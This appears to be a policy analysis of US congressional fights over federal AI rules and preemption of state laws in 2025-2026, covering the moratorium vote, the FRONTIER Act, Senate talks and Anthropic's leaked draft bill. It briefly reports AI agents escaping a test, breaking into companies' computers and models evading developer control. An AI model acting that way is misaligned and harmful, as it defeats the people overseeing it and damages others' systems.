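The Senate took up the bill under reconciliation, so each provision needed a real connection to the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition of funding. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional broadband grants, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Senate parliamentarian accepted the condition, but it gave states another reason to object. The bill offered $500 million in new money, and campaigners warned that states that kept regulating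 AI could also lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, Axios reported.

Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators from all 50 states opposed the plan. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told the Texas Tribune (2025) that it was "federal overreach" and would stop Texas from enforcing its law against AI-generated child pornography. On the other side, Sam Altman had told Cruz that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Industry groups warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

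Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, was the loudest Republican critic in the Senate. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But Axios (2025) reported quick objections to a clause requiring states to prove that even these laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law that made a company redesign its chatbot for children might well fail that test. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next evening and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in proposing to delete the whole provision. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

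That vote makes the Senate look far more united than it was. Cruz voted to delete his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote Cruz saying the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked likely to survive only hours earlier.

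The number of votes needed makes this believable. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, and a tied vote would have defeated the amendment, so they needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Susan Collins of Maine and Josh Hawley of Missouri gave them three. The outcome therefore depended on a few senators, and once the amendment had enough votes to pass, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting against their own governors' position.

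The 99 senators also had different reasons for their votes. Some rejected any federal override, while Cantwell said the vote would let Congress work on a national framework. The result is good evidence that the Senate would not take away state laws and give nothing in return, but it is little evidence of whether senators would accept a trade.

### The defence bill and the December order

Cruz tried again in September 2025. According to Biometric Update, he published a legislative framework, promised to revive the ten-year moratorium, and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations.

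In November, House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it can carry a provision that would not pass alone, but a divisive addition puts the whole bill at risk. House Republicans dropped the idea, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*, and Hawley was again among the Republican senators who opposed a moratorium.

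Trump then acted without Congress. In an order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up its task force within 30 days and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90. He also directed Commerce to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, much as Cruz had proposed, and asked two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The Markup reported that the order worried officials.

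The order exempted some state laws from the proposed federal statute, but not from the task force's lawsuits. The exemptions covered laws on child safety, on data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Frontier safety laws were not exempted, so SB 53 was exposed to both the lawsuits and the statute. The exemptions showed that the White House had learned from the summer, when children's safety was a major reason the Blackburn compromise failed.

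### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, had persuaded her to act. On 4 June they and four colleagues published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

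The draft was an explicit trade. Large developers would take on federal duties, including outside audits, and for three years states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. The federal AI testing centre would also lose its powers after three years, so Congress would have had to renew both sides of the trade to keep them.

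Both AI safety advocates and industry objected to parts of the bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but not its preemption. NetChoice, an industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime". Labour groups were also opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

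The most careful criticism of the draft came from Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who wanted a federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Bullock would have accepted a one-to-one exchange, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replaced state rules on the same subjects, but the draft appeared to override much more state law than that.

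His argument depends on how judges would interpret "specifically regulating". In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, a matter reserved for federal law. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law on chatbot operators if the companies could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock expected the draft to override parts of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems to produce child abuse material, and thought that many states' chatbot laws were at risk. He cared even more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models became more dangerous.

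His reading is a prediction, because no court has interpreted the phrase. Still, the uncertainty was a problem for the sponsors because it gave child-safety groups a reason to oppose a bill about something else.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and their fellow sponsors, three from each party, introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their laws on child safety, on how people use AI and on their own procurement.

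This was close to the exchange Bullock had asked for, and he now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His change of mind suggests that the breadth of the preemption had been the main obstacle, though the new bill also gave the government an emergency power over dangerous models. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collects similar praise from Encode AI and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

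A sponsor's list of praise leaves out people who disliked the bill, and even some on the list had reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, wanted state laws to stay in effect until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, so preemption on the day of enactment could have left at least six months with neither set of rules fully in effect. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) also combines praise with criticism.

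The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as still pending there in September. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. But he didn't make the bill the party's own, and some Democrats still disliked its preemption provisions.

### Blackburn's package

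Blackburn had done more than anyone to defeat the moratorium, but by then she was proposing preemption herself. Her package combined preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice and appearance. She and Cruz took it to Trump on 20 July 2026 but left without his final endorsement, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026).

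Her support for preemption is consistent with her complaint a year earlier that only the states had protected children and artists. She was willing to limit the states if federal law included those protections. But the two chambers disagreed about the children's bill. The Senate had passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, and the House did not pass it. In June 2026 the House advanced its own version, which lacked the Senate's support largely because it left out a duty of care. Combining preemption with the popular cause of protecting children therefore gave Congress a second dispute to resolve. By 21 July, both chambers were due to be in session on only 33 more working days that year.

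### The Senate talks

Cruz was also negotiating with John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune and Klobuchar had got a milder AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. In early September, after Jacob Coxon's public warning about the two companies he had worked for, the negotiators seemed close to agreement. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks considered the senators' bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and that it might be introduced within a week. OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection".

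The negotiators never introduced the bill. The draft combined preemption of state laws with new federal powers, and Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Republicans wanted industry to have a larger role, and Tillis thought companies should first work out how to regulate themselves. The negotiators may also have been thinking of different dangers. Cruz said the bill dealt with biological and nuclear threats, but the incidents that had alarmed Congress involved AI agents breaking into computers.

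Cantwell did not take part in the talks. She opposed preempting state laws with a weak federal standard, and as the senior Democrat on the committee she could make it harder for Klobuchar to win over other Democrats. Further left, Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development, and Ro Khanna, a California congressman, wanted the government to certify new models.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as "frustrated" by the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Newsquawk relayed a report from Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. Those disagreements may explain part of the delay, but Anthropic's objections mattered because Democratic senators, who can vote on the bill, shared them.

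Republican leaders had also given the negotiators little reason to hurry. Roll Call reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate", and that Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". Even if the Senate had passed a bill, the House was about to leave for six weeks.

Other proposals were no nearer to becoming law. None of the five below had the leaders' backing.

| Sponsors | Proposal |
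|---|---|
| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D), Senate | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R), House | A compulsory "kill switch", and a Homeland Security power to order shutdowns |
| Kennedy (R), Senate | A kill switch that the companies control |
| Warner (D), Senate | Tests before release, with voluntary incident reports |
| Sanders (I), Senate | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in development |

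Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. He thought nothing larger was possible before the election, and probably not before January, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

### Why the trade keeps failing

Most of these negotiations were over exchanging the states' laws for federal rules. Companies and their allies in Congress will not accept federal rules that leave the states' laws in place, while supporters of regulation will give up those laws only if the federal rules are strong.

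An invented example shows when such a trade can work. Suppose federal rules can have any strength from 0 to 10, and each step up makes supporters one point better off and opponents one point worse off. Keeping state laws, including future ones, is worth 5 points to supporters, and getting rid of them is worth 3 to opponents. Supporters will accept preemption only if the federal rules are stronger than 5, and opponents will accept only rules weaker than 3, so no bill satisfies both. If getting rid of state laws were worth 7 to opponents, both sides would accept any strength between 5 and 7.

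The example also explains why narrowing the preemption helped. Many people who support regulation care a great deal about child-safety laws, but frontier developers gain relatively little by escaping them. Leaving those laws alone, as the FRONTIER Act did, reduced what supporters would lose from a deal more than it reduced what developers would gain. It is harder to compromise on the remaining issues. The three existing frontier laws are so similar that replacing them saves companies little. Companies would gain more from protection against stricter laws that states might pass later, but states' power to pass those laws is what supporters are least willing to give up.

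Timing and trust also make the exchange harder. Preemption can take effect as soon as the president signs a bill, whereas an agency has to write and enforce federal rules. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A Democrat could therefore agree with everything in the FRONTIER Act and still doubt that the administration would carry it out. Opponents worry instead that a later administration will use the same powers much more aggressively.

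Trahan revised her bill again in November 2026. The version that Hashim, Irwin and Ford reviewed in early December leaves stronger state laws in force, as does the SAFE AI Act. Leaving those laws in force meets the main objection from ARI and many Democrats, but it gives up the "single, clear national standard" that Trahan had promised developers in July. Republicans who joined the negotiations to get preemption now gain much less from them.

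The floor makes delay less dangerous because state laws would still apply while regulators prepared the federal rules. This matters for SAFE because most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, a month before the next president takes office.

### The rest of this Congress

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 is the last large bill to which anybody could attach preemption before 3 January. Its best-known AI dispute is about export controls on chips. The House Rules Committee's text of 8 December, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has nine divisions, including one on forests and one on water projects but none on AI. A federal framework as long as the Great American AI Act would almost certainly have had its own division, but a moratorium can be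 a few sentences long and could be inside another one.

### What changes in January 2027

Until the next presidential election, Democratic majorities will make it very difficult to pass a moratorium without federal rules. Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee. They will also be able to subpoena documents and witnesses. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks how members plan to use this power, and one of the first targets is Nvidia and its dealings with the Commerce Department. Investigations can reveal facts that voluntary agreements leave private, though they can't impose duties on developers.

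Three days after the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats are planning many AI bills. They have not settled on one. Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026) reports that Van Hollen, the Maryland senator challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a bipartisan joint committee. In November, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described another proposal, a select committee on AI. Such a committee could build expertise that Congress lacks. It could also slow legislation, because many select committees can investigate but can't send a bill to the floor.

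Democrats will control both chambers, but they will still need Republican support because ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto what passes. Preemption is one of the few things they can offer Republicans in return. Democrats may unite behind a federal floor, only for it to fail for lack of Republican votes. A ceiling that attracts Republicans may divide Democrats, as it did in 2026.

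Trump may have a further reason to refuse a statute because he has managed to act without one. On 12 June 2026 his administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, and in practice the company had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock saw this improvised use of power as an argument for legislation. A president could see it as a reason to oppose legislation, since the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have had to state its basis for each order, and the developer could have challenged the order in court.

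In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal the legal immunity of internet platforms. Congress overrode him, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But both parties wanted that bill, and the repeal was something Trump wanted to add to it. Democrats who put frontier AI rules into the next defence bill would first have to persuade enough Republicans to leave them there.

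## Does unity among supporters of regulation decide the outcome?

Supporters of AI regulation have won laws in three states but none in Congress, where they have disagreed more among themselves. Their disagreement helped to stop federal bills in 2026, but agreement alone would probably not have passed them.

### Why blocking takes less agreement

Opponents of a bill can defeat it together even if they want different things, but its supporters have to accept the same text, including which companies it covers, who does the testing and what happens to state laws.

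The federal moratorium of 2025 threatened child-safety laws, artists' rights and rules for frontier AI. Leicht, a visiting scholar at the foreign-policy think tank Carnegie Endowment, observed in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that child-safety groups and unions could easily oppose it together because "it preempts everyone's favorite idea". Leicht expected the same groups to be much harder to unite behind a particular law.

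In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members, a bill needs 60 votes to pass. The sponsors first try a bill that leaves state laws alone, then add preemption to attract opponents.

| Members | Without preemption | With preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, supporters of regulation | 57 | 43 |
| Yes, former opponents | 0 | 9 |
| **Total yes** | **57** | **52** |
| No, want no new rules | 43 | 34 |
| No, want stronger rules | 0 | 14 |

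All 57 supporters of the original bill vote for it, but it needs 60 votes and fails. Adding preemption wins nine opponents and loses 14 supporters, so the second version gets only 52 votes and also fails. Division among the supporters defeats the second version, since only 34 members want no rules and it takes 41 votes to stop a bill. If eight of the 14 dissenters had voted yes, it would have passed.

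The 14 may still be right to refuse. Suppose they value the bill without preemption at 10 points, the bill with preemption at 4 and the existing state laws at 3. If they refuse, they have a chance *p* of getting the better bill later, and otherwise they keep the state laws. Refusing is then worth

10p + 3(1 − p)

which is more than 4 whenever *p* is above one in seven, or about 14%. An accident in the meantime would make waiting more costly. But members with the same goals can vote differently just because they disagree about what the next Congress will do.

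### What research on coalitions has found

Most studies of lobbying find that agreement and numbers help. *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (2012), by David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee, found that coalitions lobbying over federal agency rules had more influence when they were larger and when their members agreed.

In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) later analysed more than 1,500 regulations that went through the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews many agency rules for the president. They expected lobbying to matter most when groups agreed, and found that it was associated with changes to the rules. In their summary for LSE (2015), they add that business advocacy in particular was associated with larger changes. Neither result proves that lobbying caused the changes, since groups may find it easier to agree on something officials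 already want.

Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) covered 56 European Commission proposals and 2,696 interest groups. Klüver used text analysis to compare what groups asked for with what the Commission did, and found that the larger side was more likely to get its way. Klüver defined a "coalition" as everybody who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together, so the result is better evidence that having many allies helps than that coordinating them does. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) similarly found that American policymakers respond to the overall structure of a conflict and not to the resources of individual lobbying groups.

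A coalition can also gain from having diverse members. *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), Robin Phinney's study of lobbying on American social policy, including 1990s welfare reform, argues that groups gain influence by working with unusual partners. Such alliances combine different kinds of knowledge and show legislators that support is broad.

*When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk's study of 50 issues in five western European countries, reports that mixed coalitions did better on issues that attracted a lot of attention but had no such advantage on obscure ones. Building a mixed coalition takes time and compromise, and showing broad support helps less when few people are following the issue.

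The kind of diversity in a coalition also matters. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) studied joint comments on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with many types of organisation, but not those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. A letter signed by both Steve Bannon and a union leader might therefore impress a senator more than it would an agency official.

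Much of this research concerns changes to rules that an agency or the European Commission had already decided to write. Passing a new statute through a divided Senate is harder, so these studies probably overstate what a well-organised coalition could achieve there.

### The preemption bargain

In autumn 2025 Dean Ball proposed a bargain between safety advocates and the tech right. As Leicht describes the plan, Congress would override a range of state AI laws and, in return, make California's SB 53 federal law. Leicht supported the exchange but thought SB 53 was too small a concession, because safety advocates already had it and did not think it was in much danger. Leicht wanted to add at least light testing before release, or some regulation of developers as companies. Safety groups would have to keep rules on other harms out of the bill.

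Leicht argued that safety advocates and the tech right should make a deal quickly because both would soon lose influence over the debate. As voters began to care about AI, politicians would concentrate on jobs and children. Leicht also warned that Leading the Future could make congressional offices afraid to meet safety groups, and argued that waiting for a Democratic Congress would not help much, since a partisan bill would still fail in the Senate.

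Leicht added in *The Devil You Know* that the tech right has money and expertise but few voters, which makes it strongest on subjects the public ignores. If it lost its place in the Trump administration, populists who understand the technology less well would probably replace it, so safety advocates who hoped for its downfall might regret that outcome.

Many of the people who would have had to negotiate the bargain liked it in principle. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht recalled meeting few people at The Curve, a Berkeley conference that brings together rival camps in AI policy, who would have refused the deal if they could have enacted it themselves. But each camp suspected the other of bad faith, and many of them had been on opposite sides over SB 1047.

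Critics of the bargain object to giving up state laws in exchange for federal rules. Brendan Steinhauser said of the June House draft that its federal framework "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards", according to Your AI Reference (2026). The losses would also fall on the wrong people, because frontier safety groups would get the federal rules they wanted, while groups concerned with discrimination or employment could lose state laws and get nothing back. A deal that united safety advocates with the tech right could thus break up the coalition that defeated the moratorium.

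Leicht accepted that a deal would hurt safety groups within their own coalition, and suggested that they negotiate privately until the deal looked likely to pass. Negotiating privately might make a deal easier to reach, but it would make a leak more damaging.

Events have so far favoured the people who refused. Leicht expected fewer opportunities for frontier legislation after the midterms, but the three serious bills of December 2026 are stronger than the June draft and leave stricter state laws in force. Leicht was right, though, that Democrats would still need Republican votes. None of the bills has passed, and it is still uncertain whether any will.

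### Expert persuasion or a mass movement?

Supporters also disagree about how to pressure Congress. Some want to build a popular movement for AI safety, while others would rely on experts who can talk to both parties.

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued for relying on experts rather than a popular movement, because a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A campaign built around a limit of 10^25 FLOP, for example, would soon have become outdated. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and measure their success by the number of deaths, but there is no such number for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

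Leicht also expected people to join mainly out of concern about jobs or the environment, or dislike of large companies, and to pull the movement towards those causes. Politicians might then dismiss even sincere supporters as organised by wealthy donors. Leicht preferred narrower groups that could speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which began as a youth organisation.

Those who favour a movement reply that moderation has already failed. SB 1047's supporters considered it a modest bill, but large companies fought it anyway. They argue that expert advocates can only ask for what politicians already find acceptable, and that public pressure is needed to make stronger rules acceptable. They also point out that safety organisations have put much more effort into research and policy papers than into speaking to unions, churches and town meetings.

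Part of this dispute is about whether radicals help or hurt moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Radicals can make moderate demands look more reasonable, or they can discredit everyone who shares their cause. Evidence from other movements points both ways:

- Herbert Haines (1984) found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money as Black activism became more radical in the 1960s.
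- Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, using the animal rights and climate movements. Reading about a group with radical tactics increased support for a moderate group in the same movement. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.
- Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.
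- Omar Wasow (2020) found that violent protests in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent protests helped the Democrats.

Leicht acknowledged that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart. That is harder when AI safety organisations share funders and staff, as they often do. In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radicals helped moderates, but not through their demands. This suggests caution about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute helps groups such as Encode, because it differs from them mostly in demanding a shutdown of frontier development. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI groups.

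Events of the past year partly support each side. Leicht had feared that popular campaigns would be accused of being artificial grassroots groups, and critics made that accusation against Humans First. The largest popular movement on AI has also formed around data centres, not frontier safety. But frontier bills became stronger as public attention grew, although Leicht had expected that attention to do little for them. The agent incidents may explain the stronger bills just as well as public pressure does.

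### What 20 organisations agreed on

Leicht also doubted that people worried about present harms would ever work for frontier rules. A union concerned about jobs has little reason to back a bill on catastrophic risk if it could have one on jobs instead. Frontier clauses in a broader bill would also be vulnerable, because sponsors who need to drop something to win the last few votes tend to drop whatever has the weakest defenders.

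The letter sent to the Senate on 16 September 2026 is the best evidence against this. ARI and the Future of Life Institute signed it alongside the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and consumer and good-government groups. The individual signatories included Alex Bores, who had lost his New York primary in June, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The signatories described catastrophic risk as "substantial" and put frontier rules first, listing chatbot protections for children among the "other important measures" that Congress should consider.

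The signatories set three minimum demands for a federal framework:

1. The government, not AI companies, must set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluations of advanced models and their development must be compulsory. Models need examination before companies use them internally as well as before release.
3. Federal law must be a strong floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

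These demands were easier to agree on than a bill would have been, because the letter does not specify which models the standards would cover, who would approve the evaluators, what the penalties would be or whether an official could stop a release. No union, AI ethics institute or frontier developer signed it.

Some signatories had recently been more flexible. Encode AI and Public Knowledge both welcomed the FRONTIER Act in July, even though that version limited state laws. Their position may have hardened after the summer's incidents. They may also have treated the letter as an opening position and been willing to accept less.

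### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had seemed to be the frontier developer closest to these groups. In June 2026 it published an Advanced AI Framework, in which it proposed giving government the power to block or deter deployment of models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic also said state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal.

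On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft contained the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which summarises Politico's report. Stopping a dangerous model would have involved these steps:

1. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.
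2. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department would ask a federal court to block the model, and would have to make its own detailed case.
4. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

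The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Anthropic's draft bill would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child-safety laws alone. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which would also have overridden some state rules but would have had the government license evaluators and set standards for them. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what made a model safe. Congress would have had to pass another law to make the rules stricter.

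Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that under the draft, judges would consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, so he thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop.

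Hashim did find improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including rules on companies' security and ways to deal with models that escape containment or automate AI research. But safety advocates' reaction was mostly hostile, and *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised within days to revise the text.

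Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's fullest early answer, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language at policymakers' request and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company still believed that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and would clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate developers' ability to shut models down. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation in some way.

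Cimino argued that the power to block models was so large that it needed protection against abuse, and that courts could act quickly in an emergency, as they can over workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited, while a loss of control over AI might be irreversible. He wanted the government to block the model at once and let the developer challenge the decision afterwards. He noted that even the workplace law Cimino cited allows a judge to issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

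Cimino also defended the damage threshold, which came from California law, though he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. In California, the threshold helps define the risks that developers must plan for, so a high number leaves some risks out of their plans. In Anthropic's draft, it also limited when the government could intervene. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs, for example, caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

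Amodei replied to another critic on 7 December, and a full Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He accepted responsibility for two mistakes: the text looked like a complete bill, and its preemption was too broad. He said he had not read it, because Anthropic had not yet begun a serious effort to pass it. The company would now support everything he had proposed in November, he said, including evaluators with employee-like access. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum standard.

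Amodei still defended a role for the courts. He argued that an agency that can block any model at will may become careless and approve too much, and that having to justify its decisions to a judge will make it prepare them properly. This is a reasonable argument for judicial review, but the review can come after an emergency order rather than before it, as in the FRONTIER Act of July.

| Minimum demand in the September letter | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's position in December |
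|---|---|---|
| Government sets binding safety standards | No | Not clear |
| Mandatory independent evaluation | Partly: required, but evaluators certified themselves | Yes, with deeper access |
| Federal floor | No | Mainly |

The draft met none of the three demands in full, although Anthropic and the signatories had all publicly asked for binding rules. Two months later, Anthropic and the signatories were much closer, and their remaining disagreement is over who writes the standards. Amodei's recent proposals have not united everyone either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

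### Does the record fit the claim?

The table compares how united the supporters of regulation were in the main state and federal episodes with what happened.

| Episode | Supporters of regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety groups united; Democrats divided | Passed, then vetoed |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | United against it | Blocked |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Mostly united | Law |
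| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Mostly united | Law, after the governor weakened it |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Mostly united | Law |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Divided over preemption | Never introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Less divided | Stuck in committee |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Divided over testing and preemption | Stalled |

Supporters were mostly united behind all three bills that became law and divided over every federal proposal that failed. This pattern fits the claim, but it depends on who counts as a supporter. Anthropic's disagreements with the Senate negotiators are an example of division if Anthropic counts as a supporter, and of company opposition if it doesn't. SB 1047 was a united effort that failed if only its campaign groups count, but a divided one if Nancy Pelosi and the other Democrats who opposed it are included.

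Unity can also result from success. Groups have more reason to put aside their objections when a bill looks likely to pass, and a weak bill gives them less to disagree about. Supporters of SB 53 had already dropped the ban on unsafe releases that made SB 1047 controversial.

Party control fits the results about as well as unity does. Democrats held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois. In Republican Utah, Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* described growing tension between the White House and Republican state legislators seeking to pass AI laws. The letter may not have been the only reason the Utah bill failed, but Fiefia, unlike Democratic sponsors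 elsewhere, faced pressure from a president of his own party.

Governors could also overrule a united coalition. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul made New York's sponsors accept a weaker law. In both cases the governor's decision mattered more than how well the campaign groups worked together.

Amodei gives more weight to company consent. He wrote in December that a veto of SB 1047 was almost certain unless at least one large AI company became neutral, and that Anthropic was not yet large enough to count. He said he spent weeks trying to soften the industry's opposition and nearly succeeded. He said the sponsors of SB 53 later compromised to get at least one large developer besides Anthropic to become neutral. He also blamed safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill in 2024 and making the subject more partisan, which helped build the coalition that opposed regulation in the next two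 years.

This account comes from a participant and presents Anthropic's compromises favourably. Its claim about company consent fits the record, since OpenAI and Meta responded more mildly to SB 53 and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Its charge against safety advocates is harder to accept, because investors and technology companies had strong reasons to organise against regulation whatever advocates wrote on social media.

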